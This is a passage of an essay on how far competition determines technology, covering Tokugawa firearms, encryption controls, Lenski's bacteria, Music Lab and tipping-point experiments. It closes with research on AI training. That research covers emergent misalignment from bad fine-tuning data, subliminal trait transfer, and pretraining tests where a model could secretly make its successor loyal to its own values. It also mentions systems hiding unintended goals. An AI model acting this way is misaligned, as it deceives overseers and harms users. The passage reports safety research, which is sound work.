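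Barnett and colleagues note that the two societies had different languages, gods and customs. Competition seems to have pushed both towards institutions that could collect taxes and field an army, but not towards the same religion. This is some reason to think that a developer could have more influence over an AI system's values than over its abilities, though it would depend on whether those values affect how well the system competes. If customers or generals prefer a system that never objects to an order, developers will feel pressure to build it.

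### Four refusals

Competition should end a refusal sooner when the technology gives a large and quick advantage, when the substitutes are poor and when rivals are close. We can check this in a few cases.

#### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from the early seventeenth century until 1867. As he tells it, the regime wanted to preserve a society with the samurai at the top, so it brought the gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese forgot how to make them. This lasted about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships to demand trade, and fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration. The new government then set out to learn everything it could from the West.

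Specialists reject much of this story. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, traces the English-language version to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, and sets out what Japanese historians have found in the archives. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors owned 200. In one group of mountain villages, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. People used them to hunt and to protect crops from animals. The government cared more about who could carry swords in public, because swords distinguished warriors from everyone else.

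The shogunate did restrict guns, but mainly their manufacture. From 1607 it required the gunsmiths of Nagahama to get approval for their work, and it paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not. In Sakai, another centre of the trade, annual output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 or fewer by around 1700, though peace would have reduced demand anyway. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes the historian Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate deliberately ended manufacture and innovation. "Ended" seems too strong if Sakai was still making guns. But Astroth's view is compatible with most of what Enomoto describes, because villagers could have kept their old guns while the government restricted the making of new ones.

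The case therefore supports Dafoe's mechanism, but less neatly than he suggests. Japan kept its guns but was no longer under pressure to improve its weapons, and later it missed most of the industrial technology that made Perry's ships possible. This weakness mattered little for two centuries because the country was at peace, the sea protected it, and the old guns and swords were good enough for keeping order. Once steamships arrived, it mattered a great deal, and the old policy collapsed within fifteen years. Competition forced Japan to respond, but Japanese groups fought over how to do so, and it was not obvious beforehand that an emperor would end up heading an industrial state.

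#### Human cloning

Nobody appears to have cloned a human being, although the technology has probably been within reach for about a generation. Barnett and colleagues accept this as a counterexample but argue that it is a weak one. A country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for the children to grow up, and longer for any large advantage. People who want children also have other ways to have them. So there has been little to gain from breaking the ban on cloning, and one generation is too short a time to learn whether the ban would survive if there were more to gain.

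This defence is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that people can agree to leave a technology alone when its advantage is decades away. The ban has held in many countries without a world government to enforce it, and moral objections seem to have been enough.

#### Export controls on encryption

In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption by classing it as a munition. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted messages while letting officials decode them. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

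Strong encryption offered a large and immediate advantage, since businesses needed to protect their data and American companies risked losing foreign customers to suppliers with better security. Weak encryption was a poor substitute, and foreign programmers could readily replace American ones because anybody with a copy of the software could make another at almost no cost. The government was also trying to withhold the technology from others while using it itself, rather than giving it up. Similarly, when Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, people smuggled the designs abroad.

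#### Nuclear power

Opposition and heavy regulation nearly stopped the construction of new reactors in the United States for decades. The country kept most of its existing reactors, which still supply nearly a fifth of its electricity. Barnett and colleagues think the refusal to build more has lasted because Americans could burn coal and gas instead at a similar cost, so the country didn't fall behind its rivals. They consider nuclear weapons the better test, because nothing else could replace them and several states built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

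The explanation is convincing, but the choice still matters. A country that builds fewer reactors will probably burn more fossil fuel, and the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. The damage falls on everyone and gives no rival an advantage, so competition didn't prevent it. A group may have a lot of leverage over outcomes like this one, which matter greatly to people but hardly affect who wins.

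### Substitutes and tests

Drago accuses Barnett and colleagues of making a claim that nobody could disprove. They first say that technologies appear almost as soon as the conditions are right, but later restrict the claim to technologies with an overwhelming advantage. Whenever people successfully reject a technology, a determinist can then say that its advantage must have been too small.

We can avoid this by estimating the advantage before looking at the result. A clear counterexample would be a technology that offered large, quick gains and had no good substitute, but that competing states had all left alone for generations. None of the four refusals fits that description. Encryption comes closest to offering such gains without a good substitute, and the refusal failed in that case. But anyone can copy encryption for free, which makes it an easy case for the determinist, and we don't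 have many harder ones.

Drago's other examples partly support Dafoe's theory. He points out that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state, because they didn't face the kind of competition that produces one. This counts against the idea that every society must pass through the same stages, but it is also what Dafoe's theory would predict. Drago also cites the Apollo programme as a case of a government bringing a technology forward by decades, but the US government paid for it because it was competing with the Soviet Union.

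Renewable energy is his best case. For a long time wind and solar power could not compete with coal. Governments subsidised them anyway, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it, and in many places the price is now competitive. Governments paid for a while to develop a substitute, and nobody had to persuade whole countries to accept a permanent economic disadvantage. Similarly, a sponsor in Arthur's model can pay early adopters to choose the technology that is behind.

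Dafoe is more doubtful about examples like this. He suspects people often exaggerate how much earlier wind, solar or electric cars could have succeeded, because the technology that won usually had lower costs at the time. Both views could be right. Subsidies may have brought cheap solar power forward by some years, while the physics of solar cells meant somebody would eventually have developed it anyway. The subsidies also took many governments and a lot of money, so the example is weak evidence of what a small group could do alone.

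Drago wants AI researchers to do something similar by building systems that make people more productive instead of replacing them. He also has a commercial interest in this, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models for individual users. He argues that there are more individual customers than companies, so developers of assistive tools will get feedback faster and improve their products sooner. He also thinks very few people can advance the field, citing reports that Meta offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. If talent is that scarce, it matters what those people choose to work on, although the offer also shows how much companies will pay to change their minds.

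The disagreement is about whether a person working with AI will continue to achieve more than the AI would alone, by enough to cover the person's wages. Drago and Mechanize agreed in 2025 that assistive tools were the more useful kind of AI at the time, but that may not hold as the systems improve, and Drago says he can't guarantee that his approach would work. A subsidy could keep assistive AI competitive for some time if the cost gap were small, but it would have to be enormous if automated companies could do the same work at a tenth of the cost.

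Inventors probably don't try every useful option, because most technologies combine older ones and the number of combinations grows very quickly. A hundred components give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Inventors can try only some of these, and the ones that get an early lead tend to attract more work. But most combinations are probably useless, and a good engineer can often tell without building them. Different lines of research can also lead to the same fact about nature. Almost any society that experimented with magnets and wires for long enough would learn to generate electricity. If history ran again, the dates, the designs and, to some extent, the order of inventions would probably differ, but people would probably still build engines and computers.

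### Where effort still counts

If people can change the order of inventions, they could try to develop the protective ones first, an approach usually called differential technological development. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which people could in principle have designed before the car. Similarly, people might develop a vaccine before a disease spreads, or make cleaner energy cheap before a country builds its economy around a dirtier source. In AI, this approach would mean learning how to make systems safe before anyone can build very dangerous ones.

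Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he considers this idea important but sees good reasons to doubt that it is feasible. To use it, a person has to find two workable paths, including one that others aren't already following. This is hard because anyone who knows which technology will work next can make a lot of money from it, so companies are already looking. The person then has to predict where each path leads, including all the later inventions that would build on it. People have a poor record of predicting even the direct effects of new technologies.

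People also have limited control over when a breakthrough happens. Researchers had the basic methods for training neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful, so having the idea early gained little. Once computers were cheap, any doctoral student could have tried the idea, so preventing it from appearing would have been just as hard. Dafoe thinks many breakthroughs have a similar window of time, and that a person can shift the date within it but not far outside it.

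Dafoe applies the same reasoning to his own field. Researchers worried about the safety of AGI did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. But companies also needed the method, because customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions. Dafoe suggests that without the safety researchers it might have arrived about two years later. This is a guess, and two years could be a long time in a fast transition, but it is a reason not to count everything a safety team does as a change in the outcome.

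Dafoe still thinks safety research is a very good investment. He would put the additional effort into problems that companies have no commercial reason to solve in time. His example is a system that has goals its developers didn't intend and hides them. Such a system might satisfy customers until it became dangerous, so its developers would get no warning from sales. He also advises being attentive when a large investment is just beginning, because it is much easier to choose another approach before the money is spent and people have built their skills around one. American cities, for example, spread out around the car, and making them compact again is now very expensive.

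Coordination could change the situation more than any single technology. The mechanism in Dafoe's theory works because somebody gains by adopting what the others refuse. If all the serious competitors agreed on limits and could check that the others were keeping to them, a cautious group would no longer lose ground. Dafoe claims that global coordination would be nearly sufficient for a good outcome, because a coordinated world could limit its use of AI to what was safe, though he admits that this is a strong claim. The difficulty would then be reaching an agreement, because the countries that would have to sign it are the ones with the most to gain from breaking it.

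Dafoe emphasises structural forces, but he also thinks that a few people can matter a great deal at pivotal moments, depending on their character and ideas. He gave this as a reason for leaving the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation he had founded, to advise DeepMind's leaders from inside the company. This is consistent with his theory, because competitors take time to overtake those who make an uncompetitive choice. How much time depends on the size of the competitors' advantage. In the equation above, adopters who started with 1% of all resources and grew ten points a year faster than the rest took 46 years to reach half. If AI let them grow a hundred points a year faster, they would need less than five.

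## Experiments that rerun history in bacteria and in human groups

The Old World and the Americas give us only two separate histories, and they began with different animals, plants and climates. In an experiment, researchers can start a dozen histories from the same point and keep them apart. If the results differ, the differences must come from chance events along the way. Researchers can also restart from an earlier point, or change one thing and measure the effect. They can only do this on a small scale, with bacteria in flasks or strangers on a website.

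### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive. The populations never mix and this strain doesn't exchange genes, so they can change only through mutation, natural selection and the chance loss of some variants (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*).

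Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) report in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that after more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations had larger cells than the ancestor, grew faster and were much fitter, meaning they outgrew the ancestor when the two competed for the same food. Many of the useful mutations were in the same genes, although they rarely changed the same letter of DNA. According to Blount, fitness rose quickly in every population at first and then more slowly. All twelve also lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar they no longer encountered.

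Six of the populations also evolved much higher mutation rates. Most are about equally fit on glucose, but not on other sugars. After 2,000 generations, the changes in fitness on maltose and lactose varied a hundred times as much between populations as the changes on glucose. The cells had competed for glucose every day, whereas their ability to use maltose had not affected which of them survived.

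Michael Travisano and colleagues then tested whether these differences in performance would last. They took bacteria from each population at generation 2,000, founded three new populations from each, and grew them on maltose instead of glucose. The 36 new populations began with very different levels of fitness on maltose, but these levels largely converged within 1,000 generations.

### The population that grew on citrate

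The liquid also contains citrate, which keeps iron dissolved. It has about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present. Biologists use this inability to help identify the species. After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved a weak ability to grow on citrate. Stronger variants had appeared by generation 33,000, and the population became several times larger.

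Perhaps this took a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time. Or the bacteria might have needed earlier mutations that happened to accumulate in this population. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from different dates and letting them evolve again. If only one rare mutation was necessary, bacteria from every date should have been equally likely to succeed.

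As Blount, Lenski and Losos recount, the researchers used bacteria from sixteen points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Bacteria that could use citrate reappeared only among descendants of bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or another nine trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. So at least one enabling mutation had probably occurred by generation 20,000. It made citrate use possible in practice, but still very unlikely in any given replay.

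Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why the ability to use citrate took so long to evolve. According to Blount, Lenski and Losos's summary of the results, the ability would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, but other bacteria were then gaining so much from better growth on glucose that they would have outcompeted a weak citrate user. The changes that improved growth on glucose also made citrate use harmful. Later mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria feed on acetate (a waste product of glucose), made citrate use slightly useful again. By then large improvements on glucose had become rare, so the first citrate users survived long enough to improve.

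The enabling mutations had a large effect more than 10,000 generations later, but they had spread for reasons other than citrate. An observer at generation 20,000 would have had little reason to connect them with citrate use. A small early change made a large later one possible, but nobody could have used it to steer. The timing also contradicts the advice to act as early as possible, because the ability to use citrate would probably have died out if it had appeared during the rapid gains on glucose.

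Robert Woods and colleagues replayed an early contest between two lineages in another of the twelve populations. One lineage had eventually displaced the other, even though it was less fit when they sampled both. It usually won the replays too, because it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. The result was fairly repeatable, but predicting it from current fitness alone would have given the wrong winner.

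### Gould, Conway Morris and the speed of evolution

These experiments bear on an old dispute in biology. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again." The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris replied that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". He collected many cases in which unrelated species had evolved similar solutions. Sabre teeth, for instance, evolved at least three times in the order that includes cats and dogs, and also in a group of South American marsupials.

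Such a list leaves out species that faced the same conditions and evolved something else, and we rarely know how many there were. Lists of simultaneous inventions have the same weakness. Blount, Lenski and Losos point out that one could just as easily list animals with no counterpart, such as elephants, chameleons and the platypus. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and its wildlife came to include flightless parrots and giant eagles. Even when two species do the same job, they may do it differently. Woodpeckers pull grubs out of wood with a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses its teeth and a long finger.

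Most of the results from Lenski's flasks support Conway Morris, though the citrate case supports Gould. But the flasks favour convergence. Blount notes that they were designed to offer one main niche, so we should expect twelve identical populations to adapt in much the same way. Blount, Lenski and Losos also surveyed 51 evolution experiments covering 17 species. Populations with a recent common ancestor tended to adapt alike, but convergence was weaker when they had been separated for longer or had lived in more different conditions. In yeast too, according to *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026), fitness gains follow a reproducible pattern, while the exact mutations and their order are usually unpredictable.

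Some microbiologists think the citrate result reflects Lenski's procedure more than contingency. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first necessary mutations took as few as 12 generations, and improvements followed within 100. In some tests they used a liquid equivalent to Lenski's but left the bacteria in it for a week instead of a day. Once the glucose was gone, a cell that could use citrate had several days to multiply while its competitors had almost nothing to eat. Under this weekly routine, Lenski's ancestral strain produced citrate users within 63 days, after roughly 60 generations.

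Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's conditions. Blount, Lenski and Losos reply that the critics needed "prolonged, intense, and focused selection" to get their mutants. In daily transfers, citrate use remains rare. Minnich and Hovde still dispute the interpretation, but in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) they acknowledge that no further citrate users have arisen in the experiment in another twenty years.

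Both results can be right, because an outcome can be highly contingent under one set of conditions and almost certain under another. The critics showed that citrate use isn't inherently hard to evolve, but they didn't explain away the replays, in which early and late bacteria faced the same conditions and only the late ones succeeded. The critics' experiment is more encouraging for anyone interested in steering. They chose an outcome in advance, changed what the bacteria needed to survive, and repeatedly got that outcome without having to know which earlier mutations mattered. But they controlled the entire environment, which a small group in a society rarely does.

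### Eight charts for the same songs

People also copy one another, which can make small early differences grow. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* with a website called Music Lab. Their 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

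The experiment measured a song's quality by its popularity among the participants who couldn't see the counts and so chose independently. This measure reflects the tastes of the people who took part, and doesn't show whether a song was good by any other standard.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. If mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs, then:

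G = (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all i and j) / 2S

It is 0 if every song has the same share of the downloads. If four songs have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is 0.25. If one song out of 48 had all the downloads, it would be about 0.98.

To measure a song's unpredictability, they compared its market share in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. Suppose a song gets 2% of downloads in four worlds and 6% in the other four. Its share differs by four percentage points in 16 of the pairs and doesn't differ in the other 12, so the song scores about 2.3 points. A song that gets 4% in every world has the same average share but scores zero. The overall measure is the average score of all 48 songs.

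Songs' market shares would differ somewhat between groups by chance, even if everyone chose independently. To allow for this, the researchers split the independent participants into two random halves and compared them, repeating this 1,000 times. Market shares differed more between the worlds than between these halves. Downloads were also more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among the independent participants.

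The researchers ran the experiment twice with different layouts. In one version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other, participants who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Inequality and unpredictability were higher with the ranked column. The page's designer can therefore change how the market behaves but can't predict which song will win.

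The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in market share, because a good song could be a modest success in one world and a huge hit in another. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank. If only one of the eight worlds had existed, its hits would have looked easy to predict in retrospect because its listeners agreed on them.

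Salganik and Watts (2009) later repeated the experiment with people of different backgrounds and tastes and got similar results. Another version, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested something closer to steering. The researchers showed some of the 12,207 participants false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not sustain itself across the whole market. Controlling what people see of one another's choices can therefore have a powerful but limited effect.

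Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where products are advertised and people discuss what they like. Their participants could take part only once and couldn't share opinions. But people who live with a product for months have more chances to discover that the crowd was wrong, so the results may not always be less predictable outside the laboratory.

### How many people it takes to change a convention

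Unlike the Music Lab experiment, the one in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) included people who were trying to change the outcome. The researchers recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on a name that everyone used. The researchers then introduced confederates, who used a different name whatever the others did.

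Each of the five trials had two groups, one in which confederates made up less than 25% of the members and one in which they made up at least 25%. The smaller minorities all failed, and by the last round only 6% of the ordinary participants, on average, were using the new name. The larger minorities all won over a majority of the others. When confederates were 25% to 27% of the group, 72% to 100% of the ordinary participants adopted the new name, and at 31% everyone did. The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group. In one trial, the failed and successful minorities differed by a single person.

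A few more confederates can make a large difference. Centola and colleagues modelled participants as remembering roughly their last twelve encounters and using the name most likely to match. If everyone except the confederates still uses the old name, and confederates are 21% of the people a participant meets, the chance that at least seven of the last twelve partners used the new name is about 1 in 190. At 25%, it is about 1 in 70. Each participant who switches then makes the new name more common for everybody else. The threshold is the point at which converts start winning over others faster than they switch back. Below it, the few converts meet too many people using the old name and return to it.

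The threshold of about 25% depends on this setting, and Centola and colleagues say it isn't universal. Earlier models of language suggested that 10% would be enough, while studies of women in corporate leadership proposed 30% or 40%. In Centola and colleagues' model, the threshold is 24.3% in large populations with the memory lengths they observed, and it is lower if people remember fewer encounters. Ten groups are also too few to locate the threshold precisely, and in their simulations of runs this short, it was anywhere between 20% and 30%.

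The task leaves out much of what makes real conventions hard to change. No participant had grown up with the old name, belonged to a church that taught it or owned a business that depended on it. When the researchers simulated people with a bias towards the established convention, the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but the simulation assumes that attachment works like a modest bias. The participants also couldn't avoid the confederates, find out how few there were or punish them, and there was no second minority equally committed to the old name.

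In a country of 60 million adults, a quarter of the population would be 15 million people, all of whom would have to keep behaving differently until others joined them. In a profession with 200 members, it would be 50 people. The result is therefore more encouraging for a group trying to change what its own colleagues regard as normal than for one trying to change a whole society. This could be different for an organisation that can pay people to act as confederates. Centola and colleagues mention research on the Chinese government's use of paid commenters, who pose as ordinary users to shift the tone of online discussions.

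### Armies, laws and large stakes

The experiments suggest that general performance is easier to predict than the particular form it takes. All twelve bacterial populations became better at living on glucose, but through different mutations. The best songs usually did well, but which of several decent songs became a hit differed between groups of listeners. A committed minority could get a group to switch names because either name worked equally well once people agreed on it. But a difference in form can later affect performance, as it did when one bacterial population began to feed on citrate.

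Salganik and Watts begin their account of the repeated Music Lab with a question the sociologist Morris Zelditch asked in 1969, "Can you study an army in a laboratory?" Researchers can study some of the processes inside an army, such as imitation and the pressure to conform. But societies also attack, trade with and learn from each other, which the twelve flasks and the eight music worlds couldn't do. A useful invention in one society can spread to others and make them more alike, or help that society conquer them and end their separate histories.

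Blount, Lenski and Losos say that natural selection "has no clear analog in human history". Dafoe would presumably object, since in his theory military and economic competition selects among societies. But selection in Lenski's flasks acts on hundreds of millions of cells through thousands of generations. There are only about 200 countries, few disappear in any century, and their governments can see what is happening and change course. Competition may push countries in a consistent direction, but we shouldn't expect it to be as reliable as selection in the flasks.

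The experiments also lacked laws and force. In the naming game, no authority could ban the new name or imprison people who used it, and the winners couldn't write their choice into a constitution. The participants were playing for small payments. People who stand to lose their income or freedom may resist a change much longer, or accept it at once if resisting is dangerous. We can't tell from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

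The experiments also provide little evidence about how long a change would last among people. Centola and colleagues watched their groups for only a short time after the new name took over. Another committed quarter of the group could presumably have replaced that name by the same mechanism.

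## Experiments on how small choices shape AI systems

Lenski's team could restart evolution from frozen bacteria. AI researchers can do something similar with a language model, a program that learns to predict text. They can copy the model exactly, train the copies with one difference and compare the results.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, to produce a base model. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. For a new generation of models, developers often pretrain again from random numbers. The new model then won't have a change they made by fine-tuning the old one, unless something carries it over.

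### Six thousand bad examples

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system.

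Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and also produced it by training models on bad advice. They trained each model on 6,000 examples from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields didn't change this way, so the cause was the content of the examples and not fine-tuning itself.

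Other researchers have since found the effect in OLMo 3 7B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the model gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After it was trained on bad advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned.

The OpenAI team looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a tool that splits a model's internal activity into about two million features. One feature was most active on words spoken by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. During pretraining, a model seems to learn how different kinds of characters talk. Training it on bad advice about cars then makes a malicious character's answers more likely on every subject, because such a character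 would give that kind of advice.

It is hard to teach a model a narrow bad behaviour without making it behave badly more broadly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how quickly a model learned from risky financial advice, but found no version that learned the advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. They also trained models on answers from an online chemistry forum. The answers users had downvoted most caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some.

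This is a large effect from a small set of examples, but it is easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code again, this time on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated misalignment on their main test. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Some behaviours on a broader test did not fully return to normal. The effect can last if nobody notices it, but a developer who does can remove most of it with little further training.

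### Traits passed on through numbers

A model can also pick up a trait from text that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, called this subliminal learning. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and punctuation.
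3. They fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than it did before.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed between copies of the same model but not between models that had started pretraining from different random numbers. Their mathematical explanation is that if teacher and student have the same starting point, a training step that makes the numbers the student produces more like the teacher's also makes the student more like the teacher in other ways, under suitable conditions.

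The effect can be fragile. In one experiment by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 97.9%, but only if the test began with the same sentence as the training examples, which introduced the model as ChatGPT. The figure was 13% with no introduction and under 1% with one that named a different model. The effect also vanished when the researchers adjusted all of the student's internal numbers instead of using the cheaper and more common method of training a small add-on.

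Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect when adjusting all of Pythia-160M, a small model. They also tested whether teacher and student need a common origin. For each pairing, they counted the students that favoured the chosen animal more than any control student did. The control students had learned from numbers generated by an unbiased model.

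| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting numbers, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting numbers and text | 37% | 2.5 points |

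A common origin therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) contradicts this, arguing that teacher and student must share their starting numbers. The result fits better with the weaker claim in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that transfer works primarily between models that share those numbers. Tang and colleagues' strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

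The common origin mattered less when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. Developers often use this method to train a small model from a large one. Tang and colleagues tried it on 30 pairs of different models and found transfer in 26. But they tested only simple preferences, mainly for animals, and nobody knows whether a complicated trait such as honesty would pass between unrelated models as easily.

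### What a model reads about AI

Fine-tuning happens after a model has learned most of what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the amount and content of the training text about AI. In some versions, about 1% of the text was artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved well or badly.

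They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could either give it the goals that the developers had specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the artificial documents | Situations not covered |
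|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training, which included more than two million example conversations, but a difference remained. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time. The rate was 9% for the model that had also been trained on text about well-behaved AI, which made up 1% of its pretraining data.

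But after post-training, the model trained on more text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make it easier to target in later training. A team expecting such text to cause lasting harm would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, and it took about a tenth as many documents. After post-training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time with the late documents, compared with 13.2% when they had been there throughout. The early documents also did not protect a model against emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned it on bad examples.

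These results come from a single run of each version, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. The models were far weaker than the ones companies now sell. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Companies also use much more post-training, and more kinds of it, than Tice and colleagues did.

### Whether models become alike anyway

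If models from different companies end up with the same values, a team's choices might matter less than these experiments suggest. The best-known evidence for this is in Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average score μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the model's answers:

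chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If x scores one point more than y and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

More capable models made more consistent choices, and their scores were also more alike, even when they came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers pretrain on much of the same text, but they didn't test this. Greater consistency could also explain part of the trend. If two models have identical preferences but half of the variation in each one's scores is random noise, their scores will have a correlation of only 0.5. If noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9 without any change in the models' preferences.

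Some of the shared preferences were probably ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But Mazeika and colleagues showed that people can change such preferences on purpose. When they retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, even on questions that weren't in the training. So models may be alike partly because few developers have tried to make them different.

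It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. Zhou and Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the scores predicted 94% of the choices that had not been used to calculate them. But offering a model an outcome it had ranked highly did not reliably make it work harder. Yamin and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), found that preferences inferred from a model's decisions described its later actions much better than the preferences it stated.

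Later tests have found that models converge in some areas but not in others. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang and colleagues gave ten models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and worked out which values their decisions reflected. The values of every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99, while the 47 human participants varied widely. The models were very close to the average of the human answers, so they may have converged on the typical opinion in their training text.

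In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models largely agreed about which kinds of question to answer, with a typical correlation of 0.79. They agreed less about which kinds of paid work to do, with typical correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models barely agreed at all. When the models could write about anything, 84% of their essays were contemplative. But when they had a computer and free time, one read astronomy news while others drew mathematical patterns.

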